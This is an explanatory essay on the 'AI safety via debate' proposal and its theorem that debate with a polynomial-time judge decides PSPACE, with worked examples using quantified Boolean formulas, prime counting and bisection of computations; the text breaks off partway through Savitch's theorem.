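# Debate, alternating computation and PSPACE: what a polynomial-time judge can decide with two optimal debaters

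## What does the theorem about debate and polynomial memory say?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training artificial intelligence. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a person, who may be unable to work out the answer alone, decides which of them won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in May 2018 in *AI safety via debate*. They also observed that if the judge is instead a computer program that has to finish quickly, and the two players argue perfectly, the program can settle every yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory. This holds even for questions where the only known direct methods would run for longer than the universe has existed. The precise statement uses terms from computational complexity theory, the field that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. Most of the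 mathematics behind the result goes back to the 1970s.

### The debate game

The simplest form of the game has two debaters and a judge. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer (the two answers may be the same). They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each debater tries to maximize its chance of winning.

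Irving and colleagues illustrate it with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she should have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to her opening answer.

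This game was proposed because people can supervise a machine directly only on some tasks. Where a person can do the task, as with labelling a photograph, the machine can learn by imitation. Where a person can't do the task but can recognise success, as with making a simulated robot do a backflip, the person can judge the machine's attempts. But some answers are too complicated for a person to check, or have a single flaw that is too subtle to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but the alleged flaw may be just as hard to judge, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the reply may have flaws of its own. A debate lets this exchange continue. In training, the two systems debate each other, with the judge's verdict as the score. Afterwards, a user can take the opening answer without the debate that would follow.

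The scheme depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether this holds for human judges is an empirical question, but one can prove it when the judge is a computer program and the terms are defined exactly.

### P, NP, PSPACE and EXPTIME

A decision problem is a set of yes-or-no questions. For example, "Is this number prime?" is a decision problem with one question for each number. The size of a question, n, is the length of the text needed to write it down. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential functions such as 2ⁿ grow much faster. For a question of length 100, n³ is a million steps, which a laptop can do in an instant, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps, too many for any computer to finish in practice.

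P is the class of decision problems that some procedure solves in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a road map contains a route of under 100 kilometres between two towns.

NP is the class of problems where every yes answer has a witness, a proof of polynomial length that a procedure can check in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku as an example, since filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. The decision problem is whether a partly filled grid, of any size, has a solution, and the witness is the completed grid.

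PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in n, however long the computation takes. One example from the debate paper is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Go, when the number of turns is limited. A program can try every continuation, one after another, while keeping only the current one in memory. This takes a very long time but very little memory. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, gave the intuition in Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time*: "You can reuse space, but you can't reuse time."

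EXPTIME is the class of problems that can be solved in fewer than 2 raised to some polynomial in n steps. One example is chess on an n-by-n board with no limit on the game's length. Each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most about 13 to the power n² positions. A program can list them all and work backwards from the checkmates.

The theorem also uses two quantifiers from logic, "there exists" (written ∃) and "for all" (written ∀). Their order matters. "For every lock there exists a key that opens it" is true of most buildings, but "there exists a key that opens every lock" is true only of buildings with a master key. The vacation question has the second form: there exists a destination x such that, for all rival destinations y, the judge does not prefer y to x. A two-move debate follows the same order. Alice names x and Bob looks for a y that beats it,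 so Alice can be sure of winning only if x is the best destination.

### Theorem 1

In the mathematical version, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a polynomial-time procedure H that returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power. We can let Alice argue that the answer to the question q is yes and Bob argue that it is no. They take turns making moves x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each of polynomial length. H reads q and all the moves, and Alice wins if H returns 1.

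By Theorem 1 of the paper, every problem L in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, over polynomially many moves, gives the correct answer to every question in L. In symbols, for each such L there are a procedure H and a number of moves m, polynomial in the length of q, such that the answer to q is yes exactly when

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, …, xₘ) = 1.

The formula is true exactly when Alice has a winning strategy, meaning she can choose each move in response to Bob's earlier ones so that H finds in her favour at the end, whatever Bob does. If the true answer is no, the formula is false and Bob has a winning strategy instead. So the debater arguing for the true answer can always win, and the central claim about lying and refuting holds here without exception.

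The judge depends on the problem. A judge for Go, for example, has the rules of Go built in. But the same judge must handle every question of a given problem, however long the question is. The number and length of moves are polynomially bounded so that H can read the whole transcript in its allotted time. The theorem assumes optimal play and guarantees nothing about debaters who are merely very good. The printed proof is two sentences long because it relies on a textbook theorem about quantified formulas. Conversely, no debate of this kind can decide a problem outside PSPACE.

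The class of problems the judge H can decide depends on the number of moves. With no moves, H has to answer the question alone, and the class is P. With one move, Alice supplies some x and H checks it, so the answer is yes exactly when ∃x H(q, x) = 1, which is the definition of NP with x as the witness. With two moves, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, and the class is Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each further move adds a quantifier and raises the class by one level, as long as the number of moves is fixed in advance. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE. Irving and colleagues match P and NP with existing ways of training AI. Supervised learning, where a person provides the right answers, corresponds to P, and reinforcement learning with a single system, where a person only scores the answers, corresponds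 to NP.

In the paper's abstract, the claim that "direct judging answers only NP questions" refers to the one-move game, in which one system proposes an answer and H judges it with nobody there to object. H on its own, with no debater, reaches only P. In the Sudoku case, H alone would have to find out whether the grid has a solution, whereas in direct judging Alice hands over a completed grid and H checks the rows, columns and boxes. The comparison in the abstract is therefore between one debater and two, and the reported gain is from NP to PSPACE.

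The one-move game already depends on optimal play. If H rejects Alice's grid, H has learned only that this grid is wrong. Because an optimal Alice would have produced a solution if one existed, H can also conclude that the puzzle has none.

### Which classes are really different

The four classes sit inside one another:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME.

The first inclusion holds because a judge who can solve the problem alone can ignore the witness. The second holds because a program can try every possible witness in turn, wiping its memory after each. The third holds because a memory of s bits has only 2ˢ possible states, and a computation that returned to the same state at the same point in its program would loop forever. Any computation that stops must therefore stop within roughly 2ˢ steps, which is exponential time when s is polynomial.

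P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME. This follows from a theorem Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in the 1960s, which shows that machines can solve more problems when given enough extra time. At least one of the three inclusions must therefore be strict. Most complexity theorists believe that all three are, but nobody has proved that any particular one is.

Theorem 1 is true however these questions turn out, but its value depends on the answers. If P equalled PSPACE, a polynomial-time procedure could answer every PSPACE question without debaters. If NP equalled PSPACE, one move by Alice would always be enough and Bob would be unnecessary. Irving and colleagues describe the PSPACE result as corresponding to agents "exponentially smarter than the judge". That goes further than the proofs do, because it assumes that some PSPACE problems need exponential time. They also write as though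 counting problems, such as finding how many primes are below a given number, were strictly easier than PSPACE, which is probably right but also unproved. They offer the result as an analogy, so these unproved assumptions do little to weaken it.

### P versus PSPACE in December 2026

No published result had settled whether P equals PSPACE by the first days of December 2026. This now needs checking, because in the autumn of 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic solved many famous problems, several of them in complexity theory. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote the next day, in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), that none of the results brought P versus NP closer to an answer.

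Two later results are closer to the subject, and they point in opposite directions. In late October OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the standard NP problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain simple type of logical formula, needs time at least 2 to the power cn, for some constant c above zero and n variables. The new algorithm is slightly faster than that, reducing the n in the exponent to about n log log n / √log n. This is still far from polynomial time, which would require reducing it to a multiple of log n. As Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm also gives nothing new for NP problems such as the travelling salesman's tour.

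On 23 November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. They show that the permanent, a certain sum of products of the entries of a table of numbers, cannot be computed with only polynomially many additions and multiplications. Ordinary programs can do much more than add and multiply, and Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, including P and PSPACE.

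Because NP lies between P and PSPACE, a proof that P = PSPACE would also prove P = NP. Equivalently, a proof that P ≠ NP would also prove P ≠ PSPACE. P ≠ PSPACE does not by itself imply P ≠ NP, so it is the weaker statement and, in principle, the easier one to prove. On 3 December, Fortnow still counted P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

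Experts disagree about how long any of this will take. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, by human or machine. In June, in *Computational Complexity*'s *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), he explained that a proof has to rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, including ones that look nothing like a search for a solution, and that nobody knows how to analyze algorithms in general except by simulating them. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%, up one point after VP ≠ VNP but down one point overall since the exponential time hypothesis was refuted. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". Fortnow's technical point looks sound, but it is weaker as a forecast. In the same June post he complained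 that he could not get an AI to write a full computer-checked proof of even a trivial fact about P, and by late November he was writing about a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP.

Williams (2025) made direct progress on P versus PSPACE in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, which proved that any computation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can be redone in memory proportional to √(t log t). It follows that some problems solvable in memory n need very nearly n² steps. Separating P from PSPACE would require finding a problem that is solvable in polynomial memory but not in n², n³ or any other fixed power of n steps.

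## How does a logical formula become a game between two debaters?

The winning condition in Theorem 1 is a sequence of alternating quantifiers followed by a test that the judge can carry out quickly. Quantified Boolean formulas have the same form, with each move a single bit and the judge's test a short logical expression, so a reader can follow every line of play in a small debate by hand.

### Quantified Boolean formulas

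A Boolean variable has the value 1 (true) or 0 (false). A Boolean formula combines variables with "and", "or" and "not", where "or" includes the case of both. For example:

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

Each bracket is a clause, and the pieces inside it, such as "x₂" and "not x₃", are literals. A clause is true if at least one of its literals is true, and the formula is true if all its clauses are. This formula is neither true nor false until its variables have values. It is true when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, but false when all three variables are 1, because the clause (not x₂ or not x₃) is then false.

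A fully quantified formula has a quantifier in front for every variable:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ [(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)]

In words, there is a value of x₁ such that, for both values of x₂, there is a value of x₃ that makes all three clauses true. Every variable is quantified, so the whole expression is either true or false. TQBF, short for "true quantified Boolean formulas", is the problem of deciding which.

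If every quantifier is ∃, deciding whether the formula is true is the satisfiability problem, of which 3-SAT is a special case, and a satisfying assignment is a witness that the formula is true. If every quantifier is ∀, one assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula is enough to show that it is false. When the two kinds of quantifier alternate, a single assignment is not enough to show either that the formula is true or that it is false.

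### The formula game

A formula becomes a debate when Alice sets the variables marked ∃ and Bob sets those marked ∀. They set the variables in the order written, and each sees all the values set so far. After the last move, the judge puts the values into the clauses and evaluates the formula in one pass. Alice wins if the result is true, and Bob wins otherwise.

As in Theorem 1, Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true, because "there is a value" means that she can find one that works, and "for both values" means that she can win whichever value Bob chooses. In the MIT lecture *19. Games, Generalized Geography*, Sipser recommended using the game to think about quantified statements, because statements with six alternating quantifiers are common in mathematics and very hard to understand intuitively.

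The quantifiers need not alternate strictly. With three ∃ variables in a row, Alice sets three bits before Bob speaks again, which amounts to one longer move. The polynomial-length moves of Theorem 1 are therefore blocks of variables with the same quantifier. If a proof requires strict alternation, we can separate two neighbouring variables that share a quantifier with a dummy variable that has the opposite quantifier and appears in no clause.

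### A debate with three moves

The game for the example formula has eight possible endings. The table shows both endings for each pair of opening moves. For each ending where Bob wins, it also shows a clause that fails.

| Alice's x₁ | Bob's x₂ | Alice ends with x₃ = 0 | Alice ends with x₃ = 1 | Can Alice still win before setting x₃? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Bob wins: (x₁ or x₂) fails | Bob wins: (x₁ or x₂) fails | No |
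| 0 | 1 | Alice wins | Bob wins: (not x₂ or not x₃) fails | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Bob wins: (x₂ or x₃) fails | Alice wins | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Alice wins | Bob wins: (not x₂ or not x₃) fails | Yes |

Alice should open with x₁ = 1, which makes (x₁ or x₂) true whatever Bob plays. The remaining clauses, (x₂ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃), are both true exactly when x₂ and x₃ differ, so after Bob sets x₂, Alice sets x₃ to the opposite value. She wins whichever value Bob chooses, so the formula is true. If she opened with x₁ = 0 instead, Bob could win by replying x₂ = 0, which makes (x₁ or x₂) false.

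Now replace (not x₂ or not x₃) with (x₂ or not x₃):

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ [(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or not x₃)]

Bob plays x₂ = 0. Alice then needs x₃ = 1 to satisfy the clause (x₂ or x₃) and x₃ = 0 to satisfy the clause (x₂ or not x₃). She can't do both, whatever value she chose for x₁, so the formula is false.

The formula's truth depends on whether Alice can force a win, not on how many endings she wins. In the original game she wins only three of the eight endings, yet she can force a win. With the altered clause she wins four, those with x₂ = 1, but Bob can always keep her from reaching them. If both debaters set their bits by tossing coins, Alice would win more often with the false formula than with the true one.

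### Working backwards from the leaves

The table already contains a general method. Draw the game as a tree, with the empty formula at the root, a branch for each possible move, and a leaf for each ending. The judge can label every leaf as won for Alice or for Bob. Then work back towards the root:

- Where it is Alice's turn, Alice wins the position if she wins at least one of the positions that follow.
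- Where it is Bob's turn, Alice wins the position only if she wins all of the positions that follow.

A win for Alice has value 1 and a win for Bob has value 0. The value of a node is the larger of the two values below it if Alice moves there, and the smaller if Bob does. In the original example, the positions before Alice's last move have the values 0, 1, 1, 1, as in the last column of the table. After x₁ = 0, Bob can choose between 0 and 1, so the position has value 0. After x₁ = 1, both of his choices have value 1, so the position has value 1. At the root, Alice chooses the larger value, 1, so the formula is true.

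A tree for n variables has 2ⁿ leaves, so the method can take exponential time. But as with turn-limited Go, it needs little memory if it explores one branch at a time. This is called a depth-first search in lecture slides from the University of Washington.

A proof that Alice wins can omit most of the tree. It needs only one winning move at each of her turns, but both moves at each of Bob's. In the example, two of the eight leaves remain, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). With 100 variables and alternating turns, Bob moves 50 times, so 2⁵⁰ leaves remain, about a million billion.

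This pruned tree is Alice's strategy written out in full. A rule for each of her variables can sometimes describe the strategy much more briefly. Here the rules are x₁ = 1 and x₃ = not x₂. Logicians call Alice's rules Skolem functions and Bob's rules Herbrand functions. *Reintroducing the Second Player in EPR* (2026) explains that the formula is true exactly when a full set of Skolem functions turns it into an expression that is always true. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) treats a winning strategy as the witness for a quantified formula, just as a completed grid is the witness for a Sudoku. A Sudoku grid is always short, but nobody knows a way to write every winning strategy in polynomial length.

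### The order of speaking

Return to the original clauses, but make Alice choose x₃ before Bob chooses x₂:

∃x₁ ∃x₃ ∀x₂ [(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)]

Alice still needs x₂ and x₃ to differ, but now Bob moves last and can copy her. If she plays x₃ = 0, he plays x₂ = 0 and (x₂ or x₃) fails. If she plays x₃ = 1, he plays x₂ = 1 and (not x₂ or not x₃) fails. The formula is now false, although its clauses are the same as before, so its truth depends on the order of moves. When Bob moves first, Alice can choose a different answer to each of his possible moves, but when she moves first, she needs a single move that works against all of them.

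Sipser gave his students the puzzle ∃x ∀y [(x or y) and (not x or not y)], which is what remains of this game after x₁ = 1. He lost track of his argument twice while explaining in terms of quantifiers why the formula is false. He then explained it as a game in which the second player can make one of the two clauses false, whichever value the first player picks.

The order of the variables also affects how many strategies Alice has. *Strong (D)QBF Dependency Schemes via Pure Paths with Applications to Proof Checking* (2026) defines the rule for each ∃ variable as a function of the ∀ variables to its left. When x₃ comes after x₂, Alice has four possible rules for x₃: always 0, always 1, copy x₂, or negate x₂. When x₃ comes before x₂, she has only "always 0" and "always 1", and neither works.

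Speaking later never hurts a player in this game. If Alice can win by fixing x₃ before she hears x₂, she can also win by hearing x₂ and ignoring it. In logic, "there exists an x such that for all y" implies "for all y there exists an x", and the example shows that the converse can fail. Swapping two neighbouring variables with the same quantifier does not change who can win, since the same player sets both and learns nothing between the two moves.

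### Why exactly one debater can force a win

It is not obvious that anybody has to have a winning strategy. Perhaps for some formulas Alice can't guarantee a win and Bob can't either. To rule this out, write F for the part of the formula after the quantifiers, and suppose that Alice has no winning strategy. The quantified formula is then false, so its negation is true. Two familiar rules tell us how to negate a quantifier. "No x has the property" means that every x lacks it, and "not every x has the property" means that some x lacks it. Moving the "not" to the right past one quantifier at a time therefore swaps each ∃ for ∀ and each ∀ for ∃:

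not ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ F

= ∀x₁ not ∀x₂ ∃x₃ F

= ∀x₁ ∃x₂ not ∃x₃ F

= ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ not F.

The last line means that whatever Alice plays for x₁, Bob has an x₂ such that, whatever she plays for x₃, F is false, so Bob has a winning strategy. The same argument works for n variables in n steps. The players can't both have winning strategies, because if each followed theirs, F would be both true and false. So exactly one of them has a winning strategy.

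The formula with the clause (x₂ or not x₃) is false, so its negation is true. For every x₁, Bob can choose x₂ = 0, and then at least one clause fails whatever x₃ is. If x₃ = 0, the clause (x₂ or x₃) fails, and if x₃ = 1, the clause (x₂ or not x₃) fails. The one-move Sudoku game lacks this symmetry, because Alice can display a solution but nobody can display the absence of one.

The argument fails if the game allows draws, as in noughts and crosses, where neither side can force a win. It also fails if moves are secret. Suppose that, after x₁ = 1, Alice chooses x₃ and Bob chooses x₂ at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Alice wins if the bits differ and Bob wins if they match. No fixed choice guarantees either of them a win, and the best each can do is toss a coin. Because Irving and colleagues considered versions of debate with simultaneous turns, they mostly wrote about equilibria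 instead of optimal play. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

### What the moves stand for in an argument

The debate opens with Alice's claim that the quantified formula is true. Each move removes one quantifier and leaves a smaller claim in dispute. After Alice plays x₁ = 1, she has to defend the claim that for both values of x₂ there is an x₃ that makes the clauses true. Bob challenges her with the case x₂ = 0, and she replies with x₃ = 1. Every variable now has a value, so the judge can check the formula without the debaters' help.

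The vacation debate has the same pattern with longer moves. The exchange about the passport adds two quantifiers to the earlier claim about destinations. The claim is now that for every rival destination there is a flaw such that, for every defence against that flaw, the judge still prefers Alice's choice.

The analogy between the game and a debate is loose in one important respect. A debater who calls the passport service slow makes an assertion that may be a lie, but a player who sets x₂ = 0 is only choosing a value, which can't be false. The choice does leave the player defending a claim that can be false. When Alice plays x₁ = 0 in the original game, she implies that she can still win from there, and that claim is the nearest thing to a lie in her move.

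Two extra moves at the end of the game let the players make real assertions, as in Sipser's translation of formulas into a game on a graph. Once all the variables have values, Bob points to a clause and says that it is false. Alice points to a literal in that clause and says that it is true, and the judge checks her claim by looking up one variable. If every clause is true, Alice has a good answer wherever Bob points. If some clause is false, Bob points to it, and the judge will find that whichever literal Alice chooses is false. For instance, if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, Bob names (x₁ or x₂), and Alice has to claim falsely that one of the two variables is 1. The extra moves follow the usual pattern of quantifiers, since "all the clauses are true" means that for every clause there exists a true literal.

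Winning also means different things in the formula game and in a debate about vacations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and games* distinguishes semantic games, which logicians use to define truth, from dialogue games, which they use to express formal proofs. The formula game is a semantic game, so saying that the formula is true just means that Alice has a winning strategy. The vacation debate looks more like an exchange of reasons, and whether the better-supported side is also right depends on the judge.

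### Where the game came from

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* traces the connection between logic and games back to Aristotle, if a debate counts as a game. According to *Games and Logic*, modern games for quantifiers come from work by Leon Henkin in the 1950s and Jaakko Hintikka in the 1970s. The variables in these games range over arbitrary objects, not just 0 and 1. In a finite game without draws or hidden moves, one side can always force a win, a result usually named after Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1913.

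Larry Stockmeyer, a graduate student at MIT, and his adviser Albert Meyer linked quantified formulas to computation. Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, recounts that in 1972 they studied true formulas with a fixed number of changes between ∃ and ∀, one set of formulas for each level of the polynomial hierarchy. They did not claim that these problems were natural, but expected them to help classify natural ones, as later happened. Stockmeyer and Meyer (1973), in *Word Problems Requiring Exponential Time*, then allowed any number of changes. They called the resulting set B_ω, and it is now known as TQBF. They showed that it is complete for PSPACE, meaning that it belongs to PSPACE and that one can translate every other PSPACE problem into it in polynomial time.

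This holds even if no clause has more than three literals. If every clause has at most two, as in all the examples above, the problem is in P, so the judge could decide those formulas without debaters.

Thomas Schaefer's *On the complexity of some two-person perfect-information games* (1978), first presented in 1976, studied formula games in which the order of the variables is not fixed. In one, a debater may set any variable that is still free. In another, each debater owns half the variables and can set them in any order. Deciding which debater can win is PSPACE-complete for both games, as it is for several of Schaefer's games on graphs. His proof for the game with divided ownership needed clauses of unlimited length, and he asked whether the game would remain PSPACE-complete if clause length were capped. *Complexity of Unordered CNF Games* (Rahman and Watson, 2020) showed that it does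 with a cap of five literals per clause, and left the cases of three and four open.

Complexity theorists also described such games as arguments before anyone proposed using them to train AI. Twenty years before the debate paper, Feigenbaum's *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (1998) described the set-up of Theorem 1 with two players who "argue" and a referee who decides which of them is right.

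## How can a short debate check an exponentially long computation?

In the formula game, Alice and Bob can set 100 variables in 100 short moves. A computation that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps is harder to debate, because Alice can't write out every step and the judge couldn't read them if she did. So they use bisection. Alice states the computation's state at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

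### Counting the primes below 64

Irving and colleagues illustrate bisection with the number of primes below some large limit. With a limit of 64, the example is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the question is whether there are exactly 19 primes below 64, and Alice has to argue that there are. The correct number is 18, so Bob should be able to win.

Alice first splits her total between the two halves of the range. She claims 11 primes below 32, which is right, and 8 from 32 to 63, where there are only 7 (37, 41, 43, 47, 53, 59 and 61). Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split her 8 the same way. The table shows the debate through to its end, with [32, 64) meaning the numbers from 32 up to but not including 64.

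| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 64) | 19 | 18 | 11 in [0, 32) and 8 in [32, 64) | [32, 64) |
| [32, 64) | 8 | 7 | 4 in [32, 48) and 4 in [48, 64) | [48, 64) |
| [48, 64) | 4 | 3 | 2 in [48, 56) and 2 in [56, 64) | [48, 56) |
| [48, 56) | 2 | 1 | 1 in [48, 52) and 1 in [52, 56) | [48, 52) |
| [48, 52) | 1 | 0 | 0 in [48, 50) and 1 in [50, 52) | [50, 52) |
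| [50, 52) | 1 | 0 | 50 is not prime, 51 is prime | 51 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 51 is prime. The judge finds that it is 3 times 17, and Bob wins.

Alice could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else, but she would still have had to make a false claim. The judge requires her two counts to add up to the count she is dividing. If both were right, their sum would be the true total, and the count she is dividing would be right too. So if that count is false, at least one of the two is false. Alice can choose which one, or make both false by claiming 13 and 6. Either way, Bob can keep choosing a false count to dispute until the claim concerns a single number.

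Now suppose the question is whether there are exactly 18. Alice can give the true count for each half, so her claim is true whichever half Bob picks. After six rounds she is making a true claim about a single number, and Bob has no winning reply. If she instead split 18 into 12 and 6, the sum would be right but both counts would be wrong, and Bob could win a debate he should have lost.

In the version by Irving and colleagues, Alice gives running totals instead, where π(x) is the number of primes below x. She claims that π(64) = 19 and π(32) = 11, and the judge subtracts to get 8 for the upper half. She then needs only one new number in each round, and the counts for the two halves automatically add up to the total. In the debate above, her running totals at 32, 48, 50 and 51 are correct, and those at 52, 56 and 64 are one too high. At every stage, the range in dispute starts at a correct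 total and ends at a wrong one, so it must contain an error, which the last round narrows down to a single number.

For numbers of up to n bits, there are 2ⁿ candidates and the debate takes n rounds. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes, published by Lagarias and Odlyzko in 1987, takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps. For 200-bit numbers, that is about 10³⁰ steps, while the debate takes 200 rounds. The judge only subtracts and tests one number for primality, which takes polynomial time. Bob's job is harder because he has to know which half is false. If he tossed a coin each round, he would catch the lie about 51 in only one of 64 debates on average.

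Averages work in much the same way. To defend a claim about the average of a million measurements, Alice states the average of each half, and repeating this for about 20 rounds leads to a single measurement. Irving and colleagues note that the debate can't be shorter than this, even for such a simple statistic, and that a human judge needs some way to understand which measurements each subset contains. They are also unsure whether the method works for evidence that doesn't combine by a simple operation such as addition.

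### Counting problems and PSPACE

Bisection can count any collection of objects if the judge can recognise each object quickly. For example, Alice might claim that a Boolean formula has a certain number of satisfying assignments. She states how many have x₁ = 0 and how many have x₁ = 1, Bob picks one group, and Alice splits that group's count according to x₂. For the three-variable formula that opened the discussion of TQBF, she would first split the three satisfying assignments into one with x₁ = 0 and two with x₁ = 1. With n variables, the debate reaches a single assignment after n rounds, and the judge evaluates the formula on it.

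Irving and colleagues remark that such counting problems also belong to a smaller class, #P (pronounced "sharp P"), which they place strictly inside PSPACE. This is wrong as written, because #P can't be a subset of PSPACE. The members of #P are functions that count the witnesses for a question in NP and return a number, such as 18, whereas the members of PSPACE are yes-or-no problems.

Complexity theorists compare PSPACE with P^#P, the class of decision problems that a polynomial-time procedure can solve if it can get any value of a #P function in one step. P^#P lies inside PSPACE because a program can try every witness in turn and keep a running count, using only polynomial space. Nobody has proved that the inclusion is strict. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ PSPACE, because P lies inside P^#P.

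Whether #P functions can be computed in polynomial time was still an open question in late November 2026, according to a Computational Complexity post. The same post recalls Seinosuke Toda's theorem, which gives some evidence that they are hard because it reduces every problem in the polynomial hierarchy to #P. A procedure that could compute #P functions could therefore settle any question that a debate with a fixed number of moves can settle. Whether it could also replace debates whose number of moves grows with the size of the question is the same open problem, P^#P versus PSPACE. The prime-counting debate needs only the inclusion in PSPACE, so the mistake doesn't affect the argument.

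### Bisecting any deterministic computation

The running count of primes is a computation whose state consists of the next number to test and the count so far. Each step tests one number and updates the count. The same debate works for any deterministic process (one where each state has only one possible successor) if the judge can carry out a single step. Irving and colleagues give the example of simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps.

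Suppose the state is a two-digit number, and each step multiplies it by 3 and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 01, the first eight steps give 03, 09, 27, 81, 43, 29, 87 and 61. Alice falsely claims that the eighth state is 41.

Alice gives 81 as the state after four steps. This is right, so Bob disputes the last four steps, which she says lead from 81 to 41. She then gives 49 as the state after six steps. The true state is 29, but 49 is a clever choice because two steps from 49 do lead to 41, so Bob would lose if he disputed those steps. He instead disputes the two steps from 81 to 49. Alice correctly gives 43 as the state between them, and Bob disputes the step from 43 to 49. The judge multiplies 43 by 3, gets 129, and keeps the last two digits, which are 29 and not 49, so Bob wins.

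Bob can dispute the steps before Alice's midpoint if the state she gives for it is wrong, and the steps after it if that state is right. The disputed segment then always starts from a true state and ends in a false one. Alice can't avoid this by choosing a clever midpoint, for the same reason as with the primes. If the process led from the start of the segment to her midpoint, and from there to the end, her claim about the whole segment would be true.

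Let S be the number of bits needed to write down a state and T the number of steps. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so the debate takes about log₂ T rounds. In each round Alice states one S-bit midpoint and Bob adds a single bit to pick a half. The length of the whole debate is therefore about

S × log₂ T bits.

If a computation has a 100-bit state and runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the debate takes 100 rounds. Alice's midpoints take up 10,000 bits, and her opening claim and Bob's choices add another 200. The whole debate is about 1,300 characters of text, less than a page. Running the computation itself at a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years.

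A deterministic computation with a 100-bit state has at most 2^100 states, so if it runs for more than 2^100 steps, it repeats a state and loops forever. For a computation with an S-bit state that runs for T steps, log₂ T therefore never needs to be larger than S, and the debate never needs much more than S² bits. If S is polynomial in the length of the question, then S² is too, so polynomial memory is enough to keep the debate short, however long the computation runs. If the computation finishes before step T, we can let it stay in its final state for the remaining steps.

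The saving comes from letting Alice name a state in the middle without first deriving it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate without this shortcut, about the output of a logic circuit. The debaters start at the output and trace the disputed value back one gate at a time until they reach an input that the judge can look up. The number of moves depends on the circuit's depth, the number of gates on its longest path. A circuit that carried out T steps one after another would generally have a depth of at least T, so a debate of this kind about 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be impractically long. Irving and colleagues (2018) made the general point that an argument that seems impossible to shorten, because each step depends on the one before, can become a shallow tree if someone states the conclusion of the first half and the debaters then choose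 which half to discuss.

### Savitch's theorem

Bisection is much older than AI safety. In 1970 Walter Savitch used it to answer how much extra memory an ordinary machine needs to do the same job as a nondeterministic machine. A nondeterministic machine may have several possible next steps at any moment, and it accepts its input if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance. We can think of it as always guessing correctly, while an ordinary machine has to work without guessing.

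Savitch (1970), in *Relationships between nondeterministic and deterministic tape complexities*, pictured the problem as finding a way through a maze. Each room is a configuration, a complete snapshot of the machine's memory, position and internal state. A one-way door leads from one room to another if the machine can get from the first configuration to the second in one step. The machine accepts if there is a route from the starting room to an exit. Savitch proved that if guessing saves memory on any problem, it saves memory on this one.

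With configurations of S bits there can be 2ˢ rooms. The obvious way to search them is to walk through the maze and mark every room visited, but for S = 100 the marks alone would take up about 10³⁰ bits. Savitch's procedure doesn't keep marks. To find out whether there is a route from room a to room b of at most t steps, it does the following:

1. If t is 1, check whether a and b are the same room or whether a door leads from a to b.
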